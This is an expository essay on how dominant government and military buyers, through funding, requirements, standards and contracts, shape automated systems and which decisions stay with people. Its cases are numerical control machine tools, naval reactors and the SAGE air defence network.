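# How dominant government and military buyers shape automated systems and the decisions left to people

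## What a dominant buyer is and how a purchase can fix a design

Governments buy a large share of what some industries make, and in a few new industries they were at first almost the only customer. Unlike an ordinary customer, a buyer in that position can pay for research before a product exists, specify what the product must do, and withhold payment until the product does it. When the product is an automated system, such as a machine tool, an air defence computer or an AI model, the buyer is also paying for a division of labour between machine and people, in which some steps run automatically and others wait for a person to decide.

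People disagree about how far the purchaser controls that division. Some argue that the buyer decides, because whoever pays for a technology at the start settles its design for later users. Others attribute the division to the engineers who design the system and the operators who work with it. A third group accepts that the buyer has real influence, but only over its own equipment, or only for the few years before commercial customers outnumber it. The evidence runs from machine tools and air defence in the 1950s to a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. All sides use the key terms loosely, so this section defines them first.

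### Buyers, monopsonists and regulators

A dominant buyer is one whose orders or development money are large enough that suppliers design for it first. The definition depends on how suppliers behave rather than on a set share of sales. A ministry that buys a fifth of a chip maker's output may be dominant if its orders come first and pay for the factory. It may stop being dominant without buying any less if other customers start to buy more.

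Economists use the stricter term monopsony for a market with exactly one buyer. A navy is close to a monopsonist for its country's submarines, but not for office laptops. A monopsonist has the most control over its supplier, but the design it pays for doesn't reach other customers because there are none. A dominant buyer in a market with other customers has less control over the supplier but is more likely to shape what those customers get.

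A regulator binds every seller by law, whether or not it buys anything, while a company can escape a buyer's demands by giving up that customer. A buyer's demands also result in higher prices, later deliveries or fewer bidders for the buyer itself. A government can be both a regulator and a buyer. When a defence ministry tells all its contractors to use a single standard, the instruction has nearly the same effect as a law on a firm with no other customers.

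### Whose control

A human-control feature is a part of a design that reserves a decision to a person, or that lets a person stop or change what the machine does. For example, a hypothetical ship's gun can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without help. Its human-control features include a button that a sailor must press before the gun fires, a switch that halts the gun, and a key, held only by the captain, that turns on the automatic mode.

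Military writers describe the sailor with the button as "in the loop", because the gun cannot fire until a person approves. A sailor with only the halt switch is "on the loop", because the gun fires unless a person stops it. If distraction, a broken radio link or too little time keeps the sailor from acting, a gun with the button holds fire, while a gun with only the switch shoots. A buyer who worries most about shooting down an airliner will want the button, and one who worries most about losing the ship will want the switch.

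The term "human control" also doesn't specify which human has control. The button gives control to the operator. The captain's key gives it to the commander and takes some away from the operator, who may be the only person looking at the screen. The manufacturer may also have control through a usage restriction, which is a limit the supplier sets, by contract or in the product itself, on what the buyer may do with the product. These are all forms of human control, and they can conflict. A government that insists on human control of its weapons may mean that no machine should fire without an officer's order, that no company should have a say in how the weapons are used, or both.

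Formal control is the authority to decide, while effective control also requires the time, information and skill to use that authority. A sailor who has four seconds and a screen showing only the word "threat" has formal control of the gun but little effective control.

### The buyer's levers

Suppose a navy wants the approval button. It has seven levers for getting it, and they act at different stages of the gun's life.

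Development funding has the earliest influence on a design because it comes before the architecture is settled. The architecture is the basic division of the system into parts and functions, and it is hard to change later. If a gun's computer is built to go straight from tracking to firing, making it send each target to a console and wait for an operator may mean rewriting much of the software in between. Funding at this stage can also determine which companies learn to make the technology. Mowery (2011) recounts in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that by 1953 the US Department of Defense was paying for pilot transistor production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA. But a research contract doesn't guarantee market leadership. In 1959 newer firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22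 percent of federal research and development contracts in the field but made 63 percent of semiconductor sales.

A buyer who guarantees the first order determines which design a factory makes in quantity. The US Air Force did this when it ordered numerically controlled machine tools, which run from coded instructions prepared away from the machine. The promise of an order can also encourage private investment. The military paid for little of the research behind Texas Instruments' integrated circuit, the chip that put several transistors on one piece of silicon. In Mowery's account, the prospect of large contracts worked much like a prize, and the company spent its own money to win it. Costs then fall as output grows. For early semiconductor devices, each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent. At 25 percent per doubling, four doublings reduce the cost to about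 a third of its original level. A navy that places the first large order for the gun with the button therefore makes that gun cheaper than the alternatives.

Requirements are written statements of what a product must do, which the supplier has to meet to be paid. They can fix a function exactly, but the result depends on the wording. If a navy writes "The gun shall not fire until an operator approves the target," a sailor has to approve the target before the gun can fire. A supplier could meet the requirement "The gun shall allow operator approval" with a menu option that the crew can switch off. Neither wording ensures that the sailor has enough time to judge the target, so the navy has to specify that time as well.

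A mandated standard applies to every supplier the buyer deals with, beyond any single contract. It specifies the interfaces between pieces of equipment, such as connectors, message formats and programming languages. The navy could require every gun in the fleet to send a request-to-fire message and wait for a reply, and any approved console would then work with any approved gun. Firms outside the navy's supply chain will adopt the standard only if they benefit from connecting to the same equipment. Railways are a clear example of this effect, since a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines that connect to it use the same gauge, as the economic history article *Path Dependence* notes.

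Acceptance tests come after construction and before payment, and they fix the parts of the design that they measure. If the navy tests that the gun does not fire until someone presses the button, it will get a button that works. But the supplier has no financial reason to improve the display if no test checks whether a tired sailor can tell a missile from an airliner in the time the display allows. Of the buyer's tools, acceptance testing comes closest to effective control, but it is expensive because a realistic test needs crews, ships and targets.

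Contract terms determine who holds the source code after delivery, who may modify it, who pays when it fails, and what the product may be used for. A navy that later wants to add or remove the button has to ask the manufacturer unless it holds the rights to the software. An "all lawful uses" clause is another such term. It lets the government use a product for anything the law permits, without further limits from the supplier. This moves control from the supplier to the buyer without changing the product itself.

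Last, the buyer can exclude a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. Exclusion affects design indirectly, when other firms see it and adjust their own terms. How strongly they respond depends on how much of their income comes from the buyer. A company that sells one gun in fifty to the navy may not change anything.

All of these levers affect equipment the government pays for, or firms that hope to sell to it. A purchase shapes what other customers get only if they find the government's design worth having, even if they would have chosen a different one had no design already been on the market.

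### How one order can tip a market

Lock-in occurs when a design persists because switching costs more than staying, even if a rival would serve as well or better. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how this happens. He presented it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and the version that most economists cite appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 1989.

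Customers arrive one at a time, and each must choose one of two designs and keep it. The value of a design to the next customer is its own merit plus a benefit for each earlier adoption. The benefit may come from lower production costs, from bugs that earlier users found, from trained staff, or from having more people to exchange parts and data with. Write *a* and *b* for the merits of designs A and B, *r* for the benefit per earlier sale, and *n*A and *n*B for the sales so far. The next customer takes A when

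*a* + *r*·*n*A > *b* + *r*·*n*B, which is the same as *n*A − *n*B > (*b* − *a*)/*r*.

The right-hand side is the lead that A needs: the difference in merit divided by the benefit per sale.

In an example with invented numbers, every private customer values design B at 10 and design A at 4, and each earlier sale of a design adds 0.1 to its value. If neither design has any sales when the private market opens, everyone buys B. Customers choose A only if it leads B by more than (10 − 4)/0.1 = 60 sales. Suppose a government with its own needs orders 100 units of A before the private market opens. The first private customer then values A at 4 + 10 = 14 and B at 10, and buys A. The second values A at 14.1. All later customers buy A too, although each would have preferred B if neither design had earlier sales.

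Reversing the outcome gets more expensive with each sale. A subsidy of a little over 4 points would bring the next customer back to B at a lead of 100, but it would take more than 24 points at a lead of 300. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should intervene in its favour at the outset, because small subsidies to a design that has fallen behind have no effect and large ones drive out the leader.

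In Arthur's own version, half the private customers prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each preference is worth 6 points, with the same 0.1 per sale. While neither design leads by more than 60 sales, customers follow their own taste and the lead changes at random. Once the lead passes 60, even customers who prefer the other design choose the leading one, so its lead only grows. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk with two absorbing barriers. On these numbers, the contest would last more than 3,600 purchases on average, with even odds at the start. A government order for 30 units of A raises A's odds to about three in four. An order for 61 guarantees that A wins before the first private customer arrives. A buyer with modest needs can therefore have a large effect if it buys early and the other customers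 are divided.

The result depends on the numbers, though, and can easily fail to hold if they change. In the earlier example, all private customers prefer B and the government has bought 100 units of A.

| Change to the example | A's value to the next customer | Best rival's value | Lead that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | B, 10 | more than 60 |
| Each sale adds only 0.05 | 9 | B, 10 | more than 120 |
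| Converters let both designs share all benefits | 14 | B, 20 | no lead is enough |
| A new design worth 25 arrives | 14 | the new design, 25 | more than 210 |

When each sale adds only 0.05 points, the government's order of 100 machines leaves A one point short of B. Private customers then buy B, and every purchase widens its advantage. This outcome is likely when users gain little from others choosing the same design, because each works alone or needs heavy customisation.

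If a cheap converter, such as an adapter or translation program, lets owners of B use everything made for A, the government's purchase raises the value of both designs equally, and buyers choose between them on merit. Even partial conversion can cancel the effect of this order, since adapters that carry over 40 percent of the benefit raise the threshold to exactly 100.

The newcomer worth 25 beats A even with no earlier sales. A would have needed more than 210 sales to hold it off, so an order of 100 protects A only if at least 111 other customers have bought it before the newcomer appears. Where designs improve quickly, the newcomer may appear before that many have.

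Benefits can also stop growing. If they do so after fifty sales, A never gets past 9, however many the government buys. Arthur notes that when the gains from experience level off at different heights for the two designs, both can keep a share of the market.

The model also treats customers as adopting a whole design, so it does not track which parts of the government's version carry over to the commercial one. A human-control feature built deep into the architecture will carry over, but one that is only a setting, a cover plate or a page in the manual can be dropped as soon as somebody finds it inconvenient, even if the rest of the design wins the market.

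### The navy's reactor

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a military purchase that fixed a civilian design. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries off the heat and also slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Engineers had other options, including heavy water and gas with graphite. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water came to dominate despite a reputation for being inferior, largely because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market, engineers had years of experience with light water.

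The navy corresponds to the government in the worked example. It bought reactors compact enough for submarines, a requirement no electricity company shared. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how the team under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, took a reactor design intended for the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* and adapted it for the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Workers broke ground within months, and the plant was running less than four years later.

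Later customers behaved much as the model predicts. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that utility executives wanted future reactors to be safer, simpler, and easier to operate and maintain, and accepted that these would cost more to build. They also rejected every radical departure from proven technology and strongly favoured staying with light-water reactors.

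The reactor case doesn't fit the worked example exactly, however. In the example, the government places its order and then leaves private customers to follow their own interest, but here it stayed involved. Rickover's team built the first civilian plant as well as the naval reactors, and Milton Shaw, who led the work at Shippingport, became director of the federal reactor development division in 1964. Some of light water's persistence may therefore be due less to the benefits of earlier adoption than to the same officials continuing to choose it. The case also concerns the choice of a coolant, so while it helps explain how an architecture spreads, it doesn't show which decisions control room operators keep.

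### Whether harmful lock-in exists

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that stories of this kind prove less than their tellers think. Their 1995 article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separates three claims that people tend to confuse when they talk about "lock-in". The weakest is that an early choice has lasting effects, which need not be harmful. A stronger claim is that the choice turned out badly, though nobody could have known it would at the time. The strongest is that people failed to take an option that was known, feasible and better even after counting all costs. Only the strongest claim describes a failure that somebody could have corrected, and they argue that only this claim conflicts with ordinary economics. People use evidence for the weaker claims to support it.

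Liebowitz and Margolis's theoretical objection is to Arthur's assumptions. Customers in his model can't wait, and they look only at past adoptions. Nobody owns either design, so nobody can cut its price to win early customers. Without these assumptions, a market has ways to avoid getting locked in to the worse design. If B would be worth more than A once everyone used it, B's owner can sell at a loss to the first customers and earn the money back from later ones, and A's owner cannot profitably match the offer for long. Customers who can see that B will win also have reason to buy it at once. Harmful lock-in can last only if somebody knows that B is better but can't find a way to profit from knowing it, a condition Liebowitz and Margolis consider very restrictive.

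They also reexamined a favourite example, the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines with a four-hour recording time in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States. By 1983 Beta's share of the world market had fallen to 12 percent. Beta lost its early lead to a rival that differed in a way customers cared about. In the other famous case, the typewriter keyboard, they dispute the evidence that a better layout ever lost. They concluded in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a correctable mistake persisting in a market.

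This is a strong argument about private markets, but Margolis and Liebowitz themselves acknowledge that limit. In a reference article on the same subject (1998), they found no empirical support for lock-in claims about private markets and added that less is known about nonmarket settings. A military purchase is such a setting. The remedies they describe depend on an owner who can outbid the early leader, and in the 1950s no backer of a rival reactor could outspend the US Navy. They also object that Arthur's model doesn't explain why anyone would adopt a design first if every design is worth more to later adopters. A buyer with an urgent military need and public money, such as the navy, will go first.

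The reactor case still doesn't establish the strongest claim. That claim needs evidence that a better reactor was available and known to be better, even after counting the cost of developing it to the same point. Liebowitz and Margolis observe that a technology's merit is hard to judge apart from the trials it has been given, and light water had far more trials than the alternatives. It is safer to conclude only that the navy's early choice lasted, and perhaps that later engineers had reason to regret it.

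Even the weakest claim helps explain who keeps which decisions. If a navy puts an approval button into a gun and everyone's guns have the button thirty years later, the navy has shaped the division between people and machines, whether or not another arrangement would have been more efficient. But given the objection, a design's survival isn't enough to show that the buyer forced a worse design on everybody. An early lead also may not be permanent, as Sony found.

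### Built, spread, worked

Arguments about dominant buyers often go wrong by answering one question with evidence that belongs to another. Three need separate answers.

The evidence for whether the supplier built the feature is in specifications, test records and the machine itself. For the ship's gun, it is enough to find the button and confirm that the gun won't fire without it. If the navy asked for the button and didn't get it, the only remaining question is why. The engineers may have talked the navy out of it, or the price may have been too high.

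Other customers' purchases show whether a feature spread beyond the dominant buyer. The worked example suggests also checking how much users gained from one another, how easily they could convert between designs, and how soon something better came along. A feature that works perfectly on every warship in one fleet may still appear nowhere else. If it does spread, commercial customers may have wanted it anyway, so the fleet adopting it first does little to prove that the fleet caused the spread.

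The evidence for whether the approval button worked in use includes how often crews refused an approval, how long they had to decide, what the screen showed them, and whether they taped the button down. The specification and sales figures can't settle the question. A navy may get the button built and see every other navy copy it, yet still have sailors who press it automatically each time the light comes on.

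## The case that the buyer decides, from the US Air Force and machine tools

In the 1950s the US Air Force paid for numerical control, a new way of automating machine tools, which cut the metal parts for other machines. It became the standard method in American industry. Its designers also meant it to take over decisions that skilled machinists had made as they worked. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), the historian David Noble argued that engineers already had another method that would have left those decisions with the machinist, and that this method lost because of who was paying and who was choosing. He developed the argument in a 1984 book, *Forces of Production* (reissued in 2011).

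### Two ways to automate a machinist

On a milling machine, a spinning cutter removes metal from a block as a table moves the block beneath it. Working from a blueprint, machinists clamp the block in place, choose a cutter and decide the order of the cuts. They set how fast the cutter spins and how fast it advances through the metal (the feed). Then they turn cranks to move the table in each direction, watching and listening for trouble, stopping to measure, and correcting for a worn cutter or an uneven piece of metal. Most of this work takes judgement, and it gives machinists some control over how many parts the shop makes in a day.

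By the 1940s, shops could automate some of this with a tracer, whose stylus follows a template's outline while the cutter copies the movement. But somebody had to make the template first, and a part with several curved surfaces needed several templates.

General Electric demonstrated a more general method, record-playback, in 1947. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while devices on the machine turned each movement into an electrical signal and recorded it on magnetic tape. When the tape played back, motors repeated the movements and cut an identical part, accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The tape captured even the small corrections that machinists make without thinking. General Electric's engineers still expected to save on skilled labour, because one good machinist's tape could run many machines with lower-paid operators. But each new part needed a new recording, so a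 shop would always need people who could make the first one.

Numerical control starts with a programmer in an office, who describes the part mathematically from the blueprint. The programmer then works out the path of the cutter's centre, which stays one cutter radius away from the finished surface, and divides it into short straight cuts. For each cut, the programmer lists how far the table must move in each direction and how long the cut should take. These numbers are then punched in code onto a tape.

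At the machine, a control unit turns the numbers into electrical pulses. In MIT's version, each pulse moved the table 0.0005 inch along one axis. To cut a straight line 3 inches lengthwise and 1 inch across, the unit sends 6,000 pulses to one motor and 2,000 to the other over the same period. A curve is made up of many such lines. The programmer chooses the sequence, speeds and feeds in advance, and has to foresee problems that a machinist would have noticed while cutting.

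### From a research contract to a guaranteed market

Numerical control began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Traverse City, Michigan. He checked the blades against metal templates, which were inaccurate because toolmakers drew a curve through 17 calculated points and filed the metal to it by hand. In the late 1940s his engineer Frank Stulen used an IBM punched-card calculator to compute 200 points. An operator drilled a hole at each point, and a toolmaker filed off the small ridges that remained. The tolerance improved from 0.009 inch to 0.001 inch.

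Parsons then proposed that the punched cards drive the machine directly. The Air Force was interested because its new jets needed wing panels with built-in stiffening, which were very hard to machine by existing methods. In June 1949, before anyone had settled the architecture, it gave him a $200,000 contract to develop an automatic contour-cutting machine. Parsons subcontracted work to MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, which had designed automatic gun controls during the war. Within two years MIT had its own Air Force contract and Parsons was out of the project. In September 1952 the laboratory demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine to 215 people from 130 companies.

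According to Noble, only one toolmaker, Giddings and Lewis, had invested its own money in numerical control by 1953. The MIT machine used about 250 vacuum tubes and 175 relays, and even visitors who admired it doubted that the electronics would work on a factory floor.

The Air Force then created the demand itself. In 1955 the promoters of numerical control persuaded it to change the specification for machine tools it was buying for a stockpile from tracer control to numerical control. Noble values the affected orders at $100 million, at a time when only a few numerically controlled machines existed. The Air Force also bought more than 100 of these machines for its contractors' factories, paid to install and maintain them, and paid the firms to learn to use them. Among the levers, the new specification served as a requirement and the purchase as a guaranteed first order. Toolmakers now knew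 they would have a buyer if they could build a machine that met the specification.

Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on the research, development and transfer of numerical control. Research spending in the machine tool industry rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957, which Noble presents as the toolmakers' response to the new market. That is plausible, but the period starts four years before the stockpile order, and the figure doesn't separate the rise before the order from the rise after it.

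### How APT became the standard

Writing the tapes turned out to be the hardest task in numerical control. A complex part could take weeks of calculation. MIT's engineers had assumed they could easily put a machinist's skill on tape, although few of them had ever machined anything.

Their first remedy was a library of small computer programs, one for each common kind of cut. This worked for two axes, but the library grew unwieldy with three. The Air Force wanted a programming system that could handle up to five axes and that every plant could use, and it gave MIT another contract to develop one. In 1956 Douglas Ross, a young mathematician at the laboratory, responded with APT, short for Automatically Programmed Tools. APT had one general program for moving a cutter through space, rather than a separate program for each type of surface, and the user filled in the details of the particular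 part.

APT's generality made it expensive to use because it needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers. The extra information also left more room for mistakes, and Ross later said the system had been erratic and unreliable for a long time. Shops that only drilled holes and milled flat surfaces gained almost nothing from being able to describe a jet engine blade.

The Air Force still had good reasons to want a common language, which would let it change a design quickly, move work between contractors, and send a complete machining program to another plant in an emergency. It worked with the aircraft industry's trade association to make APT the standard, and in 1957 nineteen aircraft firms began developing the language jointly. Toolmakers then wrote postprocessors, programs that translate APT's output for a particular machine. Converters like these can prevent lock-in, but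 postprocessors only made the machines interchangeable and didn't help a shop that wanted to use a different language.

Many aircraft plants already had such languages, written by their own programmers, that were simpler than APT and worked. Noble reports that the plants resisted APT until senior managers overruled them for business reasons. The firms had cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses a supplier's costs and adds a fee. They could therefore pass on the cost of APT's computers and programmers, and they had good reason to keep the government, their largest customer, happy. Small firms without that subsidy had to pay for the mandated standard themselves or give up military jobs.

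According to Noble, the Air Force's backing of APT held back simpler languages for a decade. His example is NUFORM, a purely numerical language that might have made contour cutting affordable for smaller shops. The length of the delay is hard to verify, because it depends on how well such languages would have sold without that backing. But a software writer would understandably hesitate to compete with a language that the main customer required.

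### Noble's argument, premise by premise

Noble concludes that technical merit cannot explain why numerical control won. He bases this on three claims: a workable alternative existed, the buyer's money removed the usual pressure on costs, and managers preferred the design that moved control to them.

The main alternative was record-playback, which needed no computer, programmer or mathematics. John Diebold, a management consultant who wrote an early book on automation, thought it could bring automatic machining to job shops, the small firms that make parts in short runs. In the late 1950s the engineer F. P. Caruthers designed another alternative, the Specialmatic, a numerically controlled machine that the machinist programmed on the shop floor. The machinist put punched steel keys into a drum in the order of the operations and set the speeds and feeds with dials. Noble reports that Caruthers's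 company sold some to two toolmakers, but that neither the company nor the toolmakers had the capital to promote the system widely.

General Electric's prototype can fairly be called workable, but it wasn't a finished product. The engineers did the machining for the recordings in a laboratory, so nobody learned how well the system would have worked with machinists in a working shop. They had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronism. If they used a template, its errors went onto the tape, and the motors added more error during both recording and playback. Lowell Holmes, who ran the project, said that he had ideas for answering the critics but ran out of money to develop them. The Specialmatic is better evidence for this premise because it was numerical control and was on sale.

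The evidence on costs comes largely from MIT. In 1954 two economists there asked job shops in New England to estimate the cost of making parts that the laboratory had already made by numerical control. The estimates varied enormously, but the laboratory's own costs were towards the top of the range, mainly because of programming. A senior member of the laboratory noticed that numerical control had cost more on the vast majority of jobs and worried that readers would think it uneconomic. The final report said that it was competitive. The comparison suggests that a private firm had little reason to buy a numerically controlled machine in 1955, when the Air Force was ordering them on the scale of a hundred million dollars. It can't show that numerical control would never pay, because it set an experimental machine against established shops.

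Noble bases his account of the managers' preference on interviews and the labour history of the period. Machinists commonly held down their output, a practice called pacing, partly because managers tended to cut piece rates when workers produced too much. In 1946 machinists at General Electric led the biggest strike in the company's history, and the engineers' association there opposed it. Engineers from the same group started the automation project soon afterwards.

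Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on General Electric's record-playback project, told Noble that managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted, and "there was no need to get your hands dirty, or argue." Earl Troup, who worked between the research and sales departments, said record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, feeds and output, while numerical control put management in charge of them. He added, "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

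The engineers said this decades later, to a historian who described his book as a contribution to the labour movement, so some caution is reasonable. The record also contains a slip, since the 1979 essay says Parsons hid his invention from the union in his shop, but the book says the shop had no union until 1950. The central point doesn't depend on memory, though. An engineer at the toolmaker Gisholt, assessing the Specialmatic at the time, listed as an unfavourable feature that the machinist would determine the sequence, speeds and feeds. Caruthers considered this the design's main advantage.

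An engineer from a machine tool company saw the record-playback demonstration and said he wanted a machine that would do what he said, not what he did. In the essay, Noble treats this as a demand for managerial control. In the book, he also takes it to mean that the system could only reproduce what a machinist could already do.

### Parts that no machinist could record

That second meaning points to the largest problem with the argument, which Noble concedes. The Air Force wanted to machine complex parts along four and five axes, often in difficult materials, and he says this was beyond both record-playback and manual methods. On the first three axes, the cutter and the work move relative to each other lengthwise, crosswise, and up and down. The other two axes are a rotation of the table and a tilt of the cutter. Record-playback can only repeat a cut that a machinist has already made by hand,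 and a five-axis cut would require the machinist to control all five movements at once, each at a continuously changing rate.

For those parts, then, there was no workable alternative, and labour relations are not needed to explain the Air Force's choice. This may concede slightly too much, because a tracer might have done what a machinist's hands could not. In 1951 Lockheed, under an Air Force contract, asked for bids on a mill for aircraft skins with five-axis control. Giddings and Lewis won with a proposal to trace a template once, record the movement, and play it back at higher speed. But the company changed to computed tapes before regular production began, so the idea never got a proper trial.

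The concession applies to much less of ordinary metalworking. Noble estimates that machinists could already do more than 90 percent of that work. The need for five axes explains why the Air Force paid for a second method, in which a computer worked out the cutter's path, but not why small shops making brackets and shafts had so little else to choose from.

Timing also weakens the claim that the Air Force's money ended record-playback. Holmes's superior recalled that General Electric did not try to promote the system after 1949, six years before the stockpile order. By then the company had shown it to toolmakers, aircraft firms and the Air Force, and found no buyers. Some disliked the machinist's role, while others worried about accuracy or thought the system too complicated for the shop floor. Job shops might have judged it differently, but General Electric never showed it to them and sold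 controls only to toolmakers. The later order better explains why nobody revived the idea than why it failed the first time.

It also helps to separate what the Air Force wanted from what managers wanted, because the two overlap in the finished machine.

| Feature of the design | What it gave the Air Force | What it gave factory managers |
|---|---|---|
| Four- and five-axis cutting | complex parts for faster aircraft | military contracts |
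| One language for every plant | quick design changes, and work that could move between plants | eligibility for the same contracts |
| Tapes written in an office | parts that no machinist could cut by hand | control of speeds, feeds and output |

Only the item in the last row takes decisions from machinists, and the Air Force's reason for it applies only to the difficult parts. Interchangeability did not require a programming office either. One inventor of a recording system pointed out in the 1940s that a factory could copy a recorded tape and ship it to any plant with a compatible machine. APT had the advantage of also working across different kinds of machine. The Air Force could have required that for its wing panels and still left machinists to program simpler work.

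It is probably impossible to establish whether anyone in the Air Force also wanted to weaken machinists. Noble found that the Air Force had destroyed its files on the project, and he had to reconstruct its motives from MIT's archives, Parsons's papers and interviews. There is good evidence that the Air Force wanted performance and interchangeability, and that many managers wanted control of the work. The Air Force's money gave those managers a system that suited them and that they didn't have to pay for. This supports a narrower claim than Noble's, that the buyer chose the architecture and managers were then able to use it for a purpose the buyer may not have cared about.

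### Who wrote the buyer's requirement

Even the choice of architecture was partly MIT's. The 1949 contract called for a machine that could cut shapes like those in a wing section. Parsons planned to do this with a series of straight cuts at different depths, followed by some hand filing. MIT's engineers wanted a machine that could follow any curve continuously, which needed far more computation. They had their own reasons, since the head of the laboratory, Gordon Brown, was looking for a way to test a recent doctoral thesis on digital control and needed work for his staff. In December 1949 Jay Forrester, who ran MIT's Whirlwind computer project, wrote that the goals should "be worked out by the project rather than provided by the sponsors."

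The Air Force went along, and its own ambitions soon grew in the same direction. At its request, Lockheed surveyed thirteen aircraft companies about the machine they needed for large forgings. The companies asked for a large tracer machine guided by templates. None showed interest in numerical control, according to Noble, but the Air Force thought MIT's approach might meet the need.

Some people in the Air Force disagreed. Thomas Edwards, the manufacturing specialist who monitored the MIT project in 1951, thought that recorded movement would be a much cheaper way to control machine tools. He proposed an "indicer", a small office version of a milling machine that would make recordings without tying up a production machine. He convinced his superior, Joseph Columbro, while MIT's project director was writing to the head of the branch about further uses for digital methods. Edwards soon left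 the Air Force. Columbro later recalled that the senior officers knew little about the technology and felt they had already spent too much on numerical control to try something else.

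## The case that engineers and operators decide, from air defence computers and spacecraft

Officials can't specify a machine that none of them has imagined, so when a technology is new they often learn what to ask for from the engineers who want to build it. The Air Force did this when John Parsons offered to run a milling machine from punched cards. People who hold that engineers and operators decide go further. They argue that even when the buyer signs a requirement, its content can come from the supplier's ideas or from the habits of the people who will work the machine.

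Their main case is SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network for directing fighters against Soviet bombers. The US Air Force built it in the 1950s, although many of its officers had not wanted it. SAGE had just over twenty direction centres, each in a concrete blockhouse with two computers, and cost between $4 billion and $12 billion in 1960 dollars.

### A computer looking for a sponsor

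The Whirlwind computer predated the air defence plan. In 1944 the US Navy asked MIT for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft, and by 1946 Jay Forrester had decided that only a digital computer would be fast enough. Whirlwind had to respond while the pilot was still moving the controls, whereas nearly all other computers of the time did long calculations for scientists. It was also far more expensive. For the 1949 financial year MIT requested $1.5 million, about 80 percent of the Navy research office's mathematics budget.

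The historian Paul Edwards told this story in a lecture, printed in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). As the Navy lost interest, Forrester looked for other uses. By 1948 his group had a fifteen-year, $2 billion plan for computers in air traffic control, missile guidance, gunnery and military command. The Air Force had by then approved only one air defence programme, a minimal network of about 85 radar stations.

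After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Air Force needed a defence it could show the public. Its Scientific Advisory Board set up a committee under George Valley, an MIT physicist who had written to the board about gaps in the radar network. Valley wanted to connect a computer to the radars, and in January 1950 a colleague introduced him to Forrester.

Late that year the Air Force decided to make the work permanent. According to Maud Rozee's undergraduate thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital* (2015), Louis Ridenour, the Air Force's chief scientist and a wartime colleague of Valley's, coaxed Valley into drafting a letter that proposed a new air defence laboratory at MIT. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, signed it, so anyone who saw only the signed letter would think the request came from him. Ridenour then sent it to MIT's president, James Killian.

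Edwards calls the wider process "mutual orientation". The engineers taught the Air Force what digital computers could do, and the Air Force's money turned the engineers towards air defence. In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of his book *The Closed World* (1996), he argues that Cold War strategy shaped even the design of computers. SAGE, for example, used paired computers so that the second could carry on if the first failed, because a defence on permanent alert can't stop for repairs.

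In the lecture, Edwards also made the more one-sided claim that scientists and engineers, not the Air Force, were the driving force. The two claims are compatible if the Air Force set the purpose and the engineers designed the architecture. The contest between MIT and a rival laboratory supports that reading, though not completely.

### The system the operators preferred

Some officers objected to any large air defence. Air Force doctrine was to destroy enemy bombers on the ground, and spending on radar left less for American bombers. Vandenberg told Congress in March 1953 that a defence that stopped 25 percent of attackers was highly capable. A summer 1952 study hosted by MIT's new Lincoln Laboratory had aimed for 60 to 70 percent, because even a few nuclear-armed bombers could destroy several cities.

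Others accepted the need for a defence but disliked MIT's version of it. Most had learned their trade during the war and knew only analog computers, which represent quantities by voltages or turning gears and had been used to aim guns and bombs. Digital computers were unproven, and MIT's would analyse a battle and issue orders. Edwards writes that this was suspicious at best to officers with a tradition of human command. The system also seemed to leave the pilot with little to do.

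Lincoln's engineers didn't help their own case. Valley thought operational questions would take almost no effort to resolve once the computer worked. When General Gordon Saville read the laboratory's attempt to describe how officers would use the system, he told the engineers they were the worst salesmen he had ever met.

The University of Michigan's rival proposal, the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS), started from those operational questions. It extended a British system that gave air controllers better displays, and it added electronic links between sites. Harry Goode, the Michigan laboratory's director, deliberately kept it close to the existing network of separate radar stations. Rozee describes ADIS as analog, but the Air Force also wanted IBM to supply Michigan with one of its digital machines, so the electronics may not have been the main difference between the proposals.

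The two systems also differed in which officers would run the battle. According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, a history written for the Air Defense Command, ADIS would have placed control in about 25 direction centres. Lincoln's plan at the time placed it in fewer than ten higher-level control centres. The Air Defense Command, which would have to operate the chosen system, preferred ADIS. Its commander, General Benjamin Chidlaw, wanted something ready by 1955 and thought Lincoln should work on defence against ballistic missiles. Forrester later recalled that MIT had asked for perhaps ten times as much money as Michigan and five times as much time.

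MIT won without persuading the operators. Killian complained to the Secretary of the Air Force about competing programmes and said MIT was ready to withdraw. The Air Force wouldn't choose immediately, but it had few other places to get this kind of research. A committee under Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories, which had worked with MIT on air defence, reported favourably on Lincoln.

The Air Force had also let MIT look for a manufacturer. Forrester was responsible for the procurement and talked to five companies before IBM won the design contract in October 1952, according to History of Computer Communications' *Real-Time Computing*. IBM hoped to build the whole network, and that order later helped it in the commercial market. IBM told Forrester that it couldn't refuse Michigan a computer but would provide only limited staff to adapt it.

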